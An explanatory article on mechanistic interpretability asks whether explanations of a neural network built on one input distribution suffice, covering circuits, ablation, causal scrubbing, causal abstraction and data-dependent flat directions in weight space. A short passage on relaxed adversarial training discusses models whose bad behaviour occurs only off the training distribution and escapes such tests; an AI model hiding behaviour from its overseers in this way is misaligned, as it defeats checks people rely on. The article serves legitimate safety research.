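# Whether explaining a neural network on a chosen input distribution is enough

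## Mechanistic explanations, input distributions and the loss landscape

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers study the numbers stored inside a network and the intermediate values it produces to work out what procedure the network carries out. They nearly always do this using a particular set of inputs, such as Python snippets of one kind or a sample of the network's training text. The choice of inputs matters because a part of the network that does nothing on one set can be essential on another. It is unsettled how useful an explanation built on one set of inputs is to someone who cares about different inputs.

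### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its first layer multiplies the input numbers by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Each later layer takes the previous layer's results as its input, and the last layer produces the output. The intermediate values are called activations, and a unit that holds one of them is a neuron. The activations vary with the input, even though the weights stay fixed after training. Any statement about a weight's effect therefore has to specify the input, because a weight that multiplies an activation of zero contributes nothing, however large it is.

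Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It has two kinds of layer with roughly separate roles, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Attention layers mostly move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position.

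Developers choose a training loss, a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the desired ones, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to reduce the loss. As OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

Training examples come from a training distribution, which is a set of possible inputs and the probability of each. For a model of Python code, loops and function definitions are common and sonnets are very rare. Researchers build and score an explanation on a distribution too, here called the reference distribution and written D. D may be the whole training distribution, a small part of it, or a set of prompts written for the purpose. An out-of-distribution input is one that is absent from D or extremely rare in it.

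### A circuit that closes quotation marks

A small example shows what researchers hope to produce. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing the great majority of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

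The model predicts the closing quotation mark in two steps. In the earliest MLP layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks, taking a positive value at either kind. A second neuron records the type, with a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. In a later attention layer, the final position in the text attends to the earlier position where the detector is active and copies the recorded type. A positive value there raises the probability of a double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single mark. The complete diagram has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or channel and an edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes.

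A circuit is a part of the network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. This one is among the clearest because it is short, a programmer would recognise its algorithm, and every arrow in its diagram corresponds to a specific weight.

Researchers choose the input distribution D at the start of the usual procedure for finding circuits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the first step as picking a task and a dataset on which the network performs it. Researchers then divide the network into parts, look for the parts relevant to the task, and form and test hypotheses about what each part does. Barez and colleagues similarly say that in much of this work, the capability under study is simply a dataset of queries that exercise it. The choice of data therefore determines what counts as relevant before anyone examines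 the network's weights.

The two neurons and two attention channels in the quotation-mark circuit, for example, have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues report that the circuit uses 9 of them. The explanation of how the model closes strings leaves out the other 32, which are also nonzero weights. They may help with other kinds of Python code, or they may be left over from training.

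### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers test whether a circuit produces a behaviour by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the network's computation and checking whether the output changes. Disabling everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, while disabling only the circuit tests whether it is necessary. OpenAI describes the quotation-mark circuit as both sufficient and necessary, because it closes strings on its own and the model fails at the task without it.

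Removing an activation, however, requires choosing a replacement, because the next layer still needs a number as input. The replacement can be zero, the activation's average over some set of inputs (mean ablation, the method Gao and colleagues use), or its value on another input drawn from D (resampling ablation). The last two come from data, so the test depends on the choice of data in a second way. For the quotation-mark circuit, the researchers measured success on the string-closing task but took their averages over the full body of Python code used for pretraining.

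Such tests are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the computation that the network really performs, as measured by a stated test. The definition mentions a test because researchers use the term differently. In the convention that Sharkey and colleagues report, a circuit is faithful to the extent that it approximates the behaviour of the entire network, whereas Barez and colleagues say that researchers often require a circuit to be both necessary and sufficient. Gao and colleagues themselves call mean ablation an imperfect measure, and think that full confidence would require some variant of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Researchers have to run any of these tests on particular inputs, and the score is usually an average over them.

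An explanation can also start from a weight instead of a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero, run the model over a body of text, and record the positions where its predictions change. They then look for a short description of those positions to explain *when* the weight matters. They take this approach partly because a circuit covers one task on one distribution, while the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each. Their D is much wider, since it approximates everything the model was trained on, but a weight that only affects predictions on text outside D would still appear to have no effect.

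### Weight space and flat directions

Ablating one weight is a special case of something more general, which is moving the weights and watching what happens. Take a network small enough to write out in full. It receives three numbers and has three weights, and its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

If all three weights equal 1, the network adds its inputs. Any setting of the weights is a point in a three-dimensional space, called the network's weight space. Similarly, a model with a billion weights has a weight space of a billion dimensions. The loss landscape gives each point in weight space a height equal to the network's loss with those weights. Training moves downhill in this landscape and, if it goes well, ends near the bottom of a valley, or basin.

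After training, moving the weights in most directions noticeably changes the outputs. A flat direction is one along which the weights can move while the outputs on D stay the same or change negligibly. For example, if the third input number is always zero in D, then w₃ always multiplies zero and can take any value without changing the outputs on D.

A flat direction need not line up with any one weight, though. Suppose instead that the first two numbers in every input from D share the same value, x. Every weight now affects the output, and setting w₁ to zero makes the sums wrong. But increasing w₁ by t and decreasing w₂ by t leaves the output unchanged, because (w₁ + t)x + (w₂ − t)x = (w₁ + w₂)x. This flat direction is diagonal in weight space, so ablating the weights one at a time would not reveal it.

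Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, want points of equal height in the landscape to mean equal behaviour. The ordinary training loss is a poor guide to this, since two networks can have the same average loss while making different mistakes. They instead use the behavioural loss, which is the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and the original on the same inputs. The original network therefore has a behavioural loss of zero, and a direction is flat if moving along it keeps that loss at or very near zero.

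Some directions in weight space are flat whatever the data. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of two weight matrices inside an attention layer that affect the output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing on any input. But the direction of the weight w₃ in the small adding network is flat only while the third number stays at zero. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) use this dependence on data to look for directions in weight space that can be ablated on some inputs and not on others.

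Bushnaq and colleagues argue that many of a network's parameters take no part in the computation it implements, and that these parameters can obscure the structure researchers are trying to find. A description that leaves out the flat directions might therefore be much easier to read.

### Three things an explanation may be about

An explanation of a neural network may be about its outputs on some inputs, the function it computes on all possible inputs, or the steps by which its weights compute that function. These are easy to confuse, but even in very small networks, explaining one doesn't necessarily explain the others.

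Ordinary testing examines a network's outputs on some inputs. Barez and colleagues define behavioural interpretability as the study of input and output pairs from a finite test set, with the model treated as a black box. The network's function assigns an output to every input the network can accept, including those nobody has tried. If D contains only inputs whose third number is zero, for example, the adding network gives the same outputs on D with weights (1, 1, 1) as with weights (1, 1, 7). On the input (1, 3, 5), however, the first setting gives 9 and the second gives 39. The two settings compute different functions, but no amount of testing on D could distinguish them.

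Two networks can compute the same function by different steps. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a slightly larger adding network, with a hidden layer of three neurons. Suppose it adds three numbers perfectly. To test whether it adds the first two numbers first, one runs it on (4, 5, 6) and records the activation of the neuron that supposedly holds their sum, 9. Then one runs it on (1, 3, 5) and pastes in the recorded activation. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 9 + 5 = 14 instead of 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. For a network that adds the *last* two numbers first, the corresponding swap pastes in the activation for 11, and the output is 1 + 11 = 12. Both networks add correctly on every input, so only intervening on their internal activations can distinguish them.

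Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the steps a network carries out. A claim about steps, like a claim about outputs, can cover a narrow or wide range of inputs. In the Stanford AI Lab's example, the proposed match between a neuron and an intermediate sum holds if the swap gives the right answer on all inputs, and a neuron plays no causal role if interventions on it *never* affect the output. With three small whole numbers, one could perhaps check every case up to some limit. With a language model, one checks a sample, so "never" comes to mean "never on D". An explanation is distribution-relative if it claims only to account for what the network does on its reference distribution. The quotation-mark circuit, as it stands, is a distribution-relative explanation of the network's steps, because Gao and colleagues state their confidence in it for the inputs of their task.

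### The question

A network's weights are, in a sense, already a complete explanation of it, because anyone who has them can compute its output for every input. Hardly anybody would call this understanding, because it involves far too much detail. A useful explanation has to leave some of that detail out, and the difficulty is deciding what can be omitted.

Weights that have no effect on D, such as the 32 unused edges, are a distraction if the purpose is to explain how a model closes strings. But the field's stated aims often extend beyond any one D. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. They also note that some goals require more understanding than others. Monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour might require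 understanding it only over a narrow range of tasks, while formally proving it safe might require understanding it over the entire range. Someone deciding whether to release a model to the public, where some users will try to make it misbehave, cannot choose the inputs it will receive.

If an explanation concerns only certain inputs, may it leave out the weights that have no effect on those inputs? And is the remaining explanation enough for someone who must know what the network will do on other inputs?

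## How causal scrubbing ties an explanation to a dataset

Ordinary ablation can show that a part of a network matters for a task, but it is poorly suited to checking what information that part carries. For example, disabling the second neuron in the quotation-mark circuit might show that the model needs it, but not that the neuron records whether the mark is single or double. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out this gap in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* and propose a test for both kinds of claim. They randomly swap activations for others that mean the same thing under the proposed explanation, and check whether the network still performs as well. "Scrubbing" refers to removing every causal relationship that should not matter if the explanation is right. The same eight researchers developed the method at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,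 and published it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

### The parts of a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing explains a single number, which is the average of some function f over a dataset D:

E[f(x)], with x drawn from D.

Usually f(x) is the network's loss on x, so each x contains the correct answer as well as the input. The researchers are then explaining why the network gets a low average loss on D.

A hypothesis about this number has three parts. The first is a graph G of the model, whose nodes are computations and whose edges show which results feed into which computations. G must give the same value as f on every input. The second is an interpretation graph I, made of steps a person can understand, such as "does the first number exceed 3?". The third is a correspondence, which assigns each node of I to a node of G. Any node of G with no corresponding node in I is unimportant under the hypothesis.

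The correspondence matches nodes of I to nodes of G but doesn't specify how activations encode values. A researcher can propose that a neuron represents "the first number exceeds 3" without knowing which activation values mean yes and which mean no. The test only requires knowing which inputs get the same answer at a node of I. Swapping those inputs' activations at the matching node of G shouldn't make the network perform worse.

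Researchers can also rewrite G more conveniently, for instance by splitting a sum into separate terms, provided the new graph computes the same function. If a network's loss is zero on every input, even a graph that always returns zero is allowed, though it describes none of the network's steps. Causal scrubbing can therefore check a proposed explanation, but it can't guarantee that the explanation is illuminating.

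### The algorithm on a small example

Redwood Research illustrates the algorithm with a model whose input is three numbers and a true-or-false label. Three of the model's activations, A, B and C, feed into a fourth, E, which determines its answer. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, B whether the second number does, and E whether at least one of them does. Under this hypothesis, neither C nor the third number matters.

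This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. One exchanges activations that are equivalent under the interpretation. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True), so when the model runs on the first input, A can take the value it has on the second. B can't, because the second number exceeds 3 only in the first input. The other kind of swap replaces anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. C can take its value from any input, and so can the second and third numbers where they feed into A.

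The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can at once. It picks a reference input at random from D, say (5, 6, 7, True), and works backwards from the output. The draws might go like this:

| Activation | What the new input must have in common | Possible draw from D |
|---|---|---|
| E | At least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (2, 9, 1) |
| A | The first number does not exceed 3, as in (2, 9, 1) | (1, 7, 8) |
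| B | The second number exceeds 3, as in (2, 9, 1) | (0, 4, 5) |
| C | Nothing | (6, 1, 2) |

The conditions for A and B come from the input drawn for E, not from the reference input. Both of the first two numbers exceed 3 in the reference input, but after the swaps only the second one does. The hypothesis allows this because E is supposed to carry only whether at least one of the two numbers exceeds 3. If E instead counted how many do, and later steps used the count, the swap could change the model's answer and expose the error.

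At the next level, only the first number is supposed to matter to A, so the algorithm keeps the 1 from (1, 7, 8) and takes the other two from another random input, perhaps (9, 9, 3). A then runs on (1, 9, 3). B keeps its 4 and gets new first and third numbers in the same way. Finally, the model combines the results into an answer, and the algorithm computes the loss using the reference label, True.

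Repeating the procedure with many reference inputs and averaging the results gives the scrubbed expectation. If the hypothesis is right, this average should be close to the original average of f over D.

The dataset D therefore affects the result in two ways. First, researchers are trying to explain an average over D, so rare inputs hardly count. If scrubbing a mechanism raises the loss from 0 to 10 on one input in a million and changes nothing elsewhere, the average rises by only 0.00001 and the mechanism will look unimportant. Second, every replacement comes from D, so the algorithm tests only how "exceeds 3" sorts the members of D, not what it means for numbers in general.

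The combinations can still be new. D might contain no input that begins (1, 9, 3), even though each of those numbers comes from an input in D. By default, the researchers limit this mixing by drawing all the unimportant inputs to a given node from the same example. They want the mixed inputs to keep some of the correlations found in real data, though they aren't sure which ones matter.

### Why the replacements come from real inputs

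The swaps in causal scrubbing are resampling ablations, which replace a component's value with its value on another, randomly chosen input. Redwood Research prefers them to zero or mean ablation because researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task. They rarely mean that the network ignores it altogether, since filling it with enormous numbers would probably wreck the output. Resampling keeps the component's usual range and variation while breaking its connection with the right answer.

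Zero ablation, which sets a module's output to zero, can give a misleading result. Suppose a network was trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The network normally uses modules 1 and 2, but when module 2 outputs zero, it uses module 3 instead and performs almost as well. Zero ablation therefore makes module 2 look unimportant. Replacing module 2's output with its output on another input doesn't make the network switch to module 3, so the network uses the wrong information and performs worse.

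The causal scrubbing algorithm can be viewed as running a version of the network in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. It chooses a joint distribution over these copies under which each step of the interpretation receives its combinations of values exactly as often as it would on ordinary inputs from D. The researchers also proved that, of all the distributions that meet this condition, the algorithm's has the maximum entropy, meaning that it is the most random. The scrubbing therefore keeps the statistical relationships that the hypothesis calls for and otherwise adds as little structure as it can. Those relationships come from D, and a different dataset could have different ones.

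Taking replacements from data has a limitation, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in a more general setting. If an activation has the same value on every input, swapping it between inputs never changes anything, even though setting it to a new value might change the network's behaviour a great deal. The same is true of an activation that is constant only on D. In the small network that adds three numbers, suppose again that the third number is always zero in D. Every swap then replaces a zero with a zero, so the hypothesis that the third number is irrelevant passes perfectly, whatever that number's weight.

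### Results on a bracket checker

The researchers tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and each head gathers information from other positions in its own way. Numbering starts at zero, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer.

Redwood Research's basic hypothesis was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative, which would mean a bracket without a partner. Redwood Research then refined the hypothesis by specifying where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information and how head 2.1 uses each position in the string.

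The score is the percentage of performance recovered:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model) × 100%.

L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_random is the loss when the network's outputs are randomly paired with the labels. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and one that does no better than random pairing scores 0%. For comparison, the table includes a constant guess that every string has a 26% probability of being balanced, the actual proportion in the dataset.

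| What was tested | Loss | Performance recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Basic hypothesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Basic, plus sources for heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Basic, plus details of head 2.1 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Basic, plus both refinements | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

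The most detailed hypothesis recovers 72% of the performance, yet its loss is about twice that of the constant guess, which ignores the string. The constant guess would score 87% on this scale. The percentages look high because almost anything does better than the shuffled baseline. The intact network gives probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so each wrong pairing in the shuffled version adds a large penalty.

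The explanation still has some value, since the scrubbed network classifies 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. Its loss is high partly because the swapped activations preserve the network's extreme probabilities, so its mistakes are heavily penalized. The 72% figure doesn't mean that the researchers understand 72% of the network, and this measure can be negative or exceed 100%. They concluded that the hypothesis is subtly wrong in several ways, because it either misses some paths that information takes or identifies some features imperfectly.

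Scores also tend to fall as a hypothesis becomes more specific, because it then permits more swaps. A hypothesis that every detail of the network matters permits no real swaps, so it scores 100% while explaining nothing. A score is therefore informative only alongside a statement of how much the hypothesis claims. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) lists the method's inability to tell whether a hypothesis is specific enough among its failures.

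The choice of D matters here too. The network's training data mixed random strings with adversarial ones, but the experiments used only the random strings, on which the network is almost perfect. The explanation's 93% score therefore applies only to random strings, and it could be higher or lower on adversarial ones.

### Results on induction heads

A second experiment looked at how a language model repeats patterns from earlier in a text. If "Dursley" has already appeared, split into the tokens D, urs and ley, then ley is a good guess for the token after a second urs. Attention heads that look back for the token that followed an earlier match are called induction heads, and *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examines two of them in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs.

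In the standard account, a first-layer head adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of the first "ley" contains information about the "urs" before it. An induction head in the second layer compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. The query from the second "urs" matches the key at the first "ley", and the head copies the value there, the token "ley". The initial hypothesis was that the keys depend only on the first-layer head that looks one token back, and that the queries and values depend only on the token at their own position.

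On the chosen dataset, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text chosen at random. This experiment uses a different scale for its percentages, scoring a hypothesis by the share of this 0.053 increase that it recovers. Testing the claims about values, keys and queries separately recovered 90%, 79% and 51%, but testing them together recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

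The researchers then used the scores to find what their explanation had left out. Including the average effect of all the first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens brought the score to 62%. Letting the queries and keys use the last three tokens, so that the heads could match longer patterns, brought it to 76%. Some first-layer heads also attended to earlier copies of the current token. Treating these heads as if they attended only to the current token raised the score to 86%, or a loss of about 0.167. Another version reached 91% by leaving those heads and the previous-token head unscrubbed. The researchers preferred the 86% version because it made more specific claims about what the heads do.

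Scrubbing was useful here because it showed that a plausible and widely taught account was badly incomplete for this model. However, all the scores come from a selected part of D. The researchers took web text and kept only passages ending in certain tokens, chosen because induction tends to help after them. They did not check whether induction gave the right answer in each passage, partly because they wanted to explain how the model decides when to use induction. As they point out, testing a hypothesis on part of a dataset is equivalent to testing it on the whole dataset while making no claims about the rest. The 86% therefore applies only to what these heads do after the selected tokens.

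### What a high score can miss

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis only by how it sorts the inputs in D, so it can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated on D. In the example with three numbers, suppose the first number in D is always either 1 or 8. Then "exceeds 3", "exceeds 5" and "is even" are all false for 1 and true for 8, so they allow the same swaps and get the same score. On an input that begins with 4, "exceeds 3" and "is even" are true but "exceeds 5" is false, so a researcher who picked the wrong feature could make a wrong prediction.

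Strong correlation causes a similar problem. An early version of the bracket hypothesis left out the check that the string starts with an opening bracket, and it still recovered 88%. Adding the check raised this to 93%, but the researchers could not have worked out from the 88% alone that this check was missing. Redwood Research calls this a common way for a hypothesis to be partially correct, and thinks how much it matters depends on the kind of reliability someone needs.

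Some claims can't be tested because D has too few suitable inputs. Suppose a hypothesis implies that one text can replace another if both have a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. A collection of web pages probably contains only one such text. The algorithm can then only replace the text with itself, so the claim passes untested. Continuous quantities cause a similar problem because the algorithm requires exact agreement. It will not swap 3.01 for 3.02 even if the hypothesis treats them as practically the same.

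A false hypothesis can also pass when there is plenty of data. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* traces false positives to cancellation, in which scrubbing improves the network's performance on some inputs and worsens it on others. Suppose the loss is 0.2 on half of D and 0.6 on the other half, and scrubbing swaps the two. The average is 0.4 before and after, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance despite being wrong about every input. The behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares outputs one input at a time. Causal scrubbing was designed to compare averages so that a hypothesis would not have to explain the noise in a network's individual answers.

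Redwood Research describes a less artificial case, in which a network relies on a rule of thumb that works only sometimes, and other components suppress the rule when it doesn't apply. If D contains only inputs where the rule works, the suppressing components only hurt the network's performance on D. An explanation that ignores them makes the rule look more effective than it is, and this can hide that the explanation has left out something else that helps. Ignoring the suppressing components matters most on inputs outside D, where they would be useful.

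As a remedy, the researchers propose letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether the score changes. If the hypothesis leaves out the suppressing components, the adversary can add them, and the inflated score will fall. The researchers had not worked out how to do this when the adversary's description of the network has a different structure and can't be merged with the original hypothesis. They also doubt that any efficient test could reject every false explanation, and they regard explanations of networks as arguments that later arguments can overturn.

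### Failures outside the dataset

Redwood Research lists relaxed adversarial training among the possible uses of causal scrubbing. This approach needs a way to judge whether a model's internals imply bad behaviour that random sampling is unlikely to find. Such behaviour may be extremely rare, or may "only occur off the training distribution". The researchers hoped that improved versions of their algorithm might make this judgement, possibly without any human understanding the explanations. Given this hope, it would be a mistake to read causal scrubbing as a defence of explanations that hold only on D.

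The published causal scrubbing algorithm picks its inputs from the dataset D, so a mechanism that stays inactive throughout D does not affect the scores, however dangerous it is elsewhere. The researchers mention generating inputs with the required properties instead, as a solution to the problem of missing data. This would be an improvement, but somebody would still have to decide which properties to look for.

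### Causal abstraction and its measures

The Stanford AI Lab's experiment on adding three numbers uses causal abstraction, a closely related approach. Geiger and colleagues express causal scrubbing within that framework, but note that the two methods use the explanatory model differently. In causal abstraction, researchers make matching changes in the network and the simpler explanatory model, then check whether the two outputs still agree. Replacing the partial sum 1 + 3 = 4 with 9 in the run on (1, 3, 5) should change the answer from 9 to 14. In causal scrubbing, researchers use the explanatory model only to choose replacements that should not change the output. They could paste in the partial sum from (2, 2, 9), which is also 4, and the answer should remain 9.

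The two approaches also tend to measure errors differently. The Stanford AI Lab introduced interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the explanatory model give the same output. Other work from the same group reports the size of the largest subset of inputs on which a hypothesis is exactly right. If a hypothesis is perfect on 80% of D and badly wrong on the rest, this measure gives 80%, and a researcher can look at the subset to see where the explanation applies. An average loss might give almost any score, depending on how much the errors change the loss and whether they cancel. The subset is more informative about an explanation's range, although it covers only inputs that the researchers have tried.

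*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* raises a more basic objection. It describes a simple model that counts as a valid causal abstraction of another over a restricted range of inputs but makes a wrong prediction on a wider range. Its author argues that the two models' matching outputs on the restricted range aren't enough to show that the abstraction is valid there, because mechanistic interpretability is about how a model computes its outputs.

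The objection is strong if the goal is to identify the network's actual steps. But a defender of distribution-relative explanations can answer that no difference between the two models shows up on the inputs in question, and that the explanation was only meant to cover those inputs. If the same answer were applied to weights instead of activations, one explanation would be enough for both the adding network with weights (1, 1, 1) and the one with weights (1, 1, 7), as long as the third input is always zero.

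## How the data decide which weight directions are flat

The small adding network has only three weights, so one can find its flat directions by inspection. For networks with millions of weights, Bushnaq and colleagues look for flat directions by calculating how quickly the behavioural loss rises as the weights move away from their original values.

### The curvature of the behavioural loss

Let θ* be the original weights, θ an altered set of weights, and f_θ(x) the output that the weights θ produce on the input x. In symbols, the behavioural loss is

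L_B(θ) = average over x in D of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

If the network has several outputs, ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all of them. The correct answers don't appear in this formula, so an altered network has to reproduce the original's mistakes too. The loss is never negative and equals zero at θ*, so the original weights are always at a minimum, even if training stopped early. For language models, whose outputs are probabilities, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, may be better than squared differences.

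Now change the weights by a small amount v. If the network has one output, that output changes by approximately g(x)·v. Here g(x) is the gradient, a list of how fast the output on x rises with each weight, and the dot means multiplying each entry by the change in the matching weight and adding up the products. Therefore

L_B(θ* + v) ≈ average over x in D of (g(x)·v)².

The Hessian is the table of a function's second derivatives, which describe its curvature. Differentiating the approximation twice gives the entry for weights i and j:

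H_ij = 2 × average over x in D of g_i(x) g_j(x).

A network with several outputs has one such term for each output, and the terms add up. (Bushnaq and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, which doesn't affect which directions are flat.) The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature along it. A direction with an eigenvalue of zero is flat, at least for small changes.

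An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so a direction v has zero curvature only if g(x)·v = 0 for every input x in D. Adding inputs to D can therefore remove flat directions but never create them. A small D leaves many flat directions, because each input rules out at most one per output. On a set of 100 inputs, a network with 1,000 weights and one output has at least 900 independent directions with zero curvature.

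### A network with two weights

Take a network with output f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and weights (2, 5). Suppose D contains only the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), in equal proportions. The network outputs 7 on the first and −7 on the second. Changing the weights by (a, b) changes these outputs by a + b and −(a + b), so the behavioural loss is exactly (a + b)².

The Hessian gives the same result. The gradient of this network's output is the input, either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Every product of two gradient entries is therefore 1, and all four entries of the Hessian are 2. Its eigenvalue is 4 along the direction (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). The adding network had the same diagonal flat direction when its first two inputs were equal.

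The original weights are a mixture of the two directions:

(2, 5) = 3.5 × (1, 1) − 1.5 × (1, −1).

Removing the flat component leaves (3.5, 3.5), which still gives 7 and −7 on D. The network is now simpler to describe, because it adds the two numbers in its input and multiplies the sum by 3.5. But on the input (1, −1), the original network outputs 2 − 5 = −3 and the simplified one outputs 0. The original gives the second number more weight than the first, which can't be detected from its outputs on D.

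There is also more than one way to remove a flat direction. Any two weights that sum to 7 behave identically on D, including (7, 0), which has the even shorter description "seven times the first number". Bushnaq and colleagues use a construction like (7, 0) to show that flat directions can be replaced with missing connections. When one activation always duplicates others on D, they move its weights onto the others and disconnect it. On (1, −1), however, the weights (7, 0) give 7. So three settings that behave identically on D give −3, 0 and 7 on the same new input. Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, would favour (3.5, 3.5), which has the smallest sum of squares.

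### Three sources of flatness

In a larger network, the output's gradient with respect to the weight from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer is the activation of neuron j times the rate at which the output changes with neuron i's total input. Bushnaq and colleagues trace two kinds of flatness to these two factors, and a third to the way ReLU neurons, which output their total input when it is positive and zero otherwise, switch on and off.

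The first source is linear dependence between activations. Suppose neuron 3's activation equals the sum of the activations of neurons 1 and 2 on every input in D. For any neuron in the next layer, adding t to its weights on neurons 1 and 2 and subtracting t from its weight on neuron 3 then leaves its total input unchanged. This works independently for each neuron in the next layer, so if that layer has 512 neurons, a single dependence creates 512 flat directions. The two-weight network is the smallest case, with one dependence (x₁ = x₂) and one neuron receiving the inputs. An activation that is constant on D also counts as a dependence, because adjusting a bias, the constant added to a neuron's total input, can offset any change in that activation's weight.

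Linear dependence can also occur among the gradients. If the output always responds equally to the total inputs of two neurons, raising one input and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged. An extreme case is a ReLU neuron whose total input is clearly negative on every member of D. The output doesn't respond to this neuron, so its incoming weights can all move freely until it starts to fire. This kind of flatness is less reliable than the first, because gradients only describe the effects of small changes. Along some of these directions the Hessian is zero but the loss still rises, though more slowly than quadratically.

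The third source is synchronised neurons, Bushnaq and colleagues' term for neurons that are on for exactly the same inputs in D. Suppose two neurons have total inputs p and q, and the network's output is ReLU(p) + ReLU(q). If p and q always have the same sign on D, the output is p + q when both are positive and zero when both are negative. A single neuron that computes ReLU(p + q) gives the same output on D. For p = 3 and q = 1, both networks output 4. But for p = 3 and q = −1, which no input in D produces, the original network outputs 3 and the merged one outputs 2. The weights can also move gradually from one network to the other without changing the outputs on D, so a flat path connects the two.

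A block of k synchronised neurons can contribute up to k² flat directions. Two attention heads in the same layer have a similar freedom if they always attend to the same positions on D. For heads of width 32, one such pair can add as many as 2 × 32² = 2,048 directions. These counts overlap because the same direction can be flat for more than one reason. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect the three sources to explain all the flatness in real networks, and they expect most dependence and synchronisation in practice to be approximate.

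### Flat on D and flat everywhere

Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change the network's output on any input, and neither does rescaling the two attention matrices that matter only through their product. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so 3 × ReLU(2x) equals 6 × ReLU(x) for every x. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general rule that one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. A researcher can therefore fix the scale of every neuron by convention without losing anything, because the simplified network computes the same function and would make the same mistakes on an adversarial input.

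*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) separates such symmetries from two weaker kinds: data-dependent symmetries, which preserve the outputs on a particular set of inputs, and distribution symmetries, which preserve only an average over a distribution. The behavioural loss rules out changes that preserve only an average, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two kinds. The Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero both for a rescaling and for the direction (1, −1) in the two-weight network, although only moving along (1, −1) can change the network's behaviour outside D. Telling them apart requires either an algebraic argument about the architecture or inputs from outside D. The algebraic argument can miss symmetries, since some ReLU networks have hidden ones beyond rescaling and reordering their neurons.

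Data-dependent flatness can involve large weight changes as well as small ones. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit recipe for a network with one hidden layer that has more neurons than D has inputs. After changing a hidden neuron arbitrarily, one solves linear equations for new outgoing weights on as many other neurons as D has inputs, so that they cancel the effect. This works if those compensating neurons respond to the inputs in sufficiently different ways. If the network has 100 hidden neurons and one output, and D contains ten inputs of five numbers each, 540 of the network's 600 weights can take any value as long as the others compensate. Such a D is far too small for a serious explanation, but the example shows how little a handful of test prompts can constrain a network's weights.

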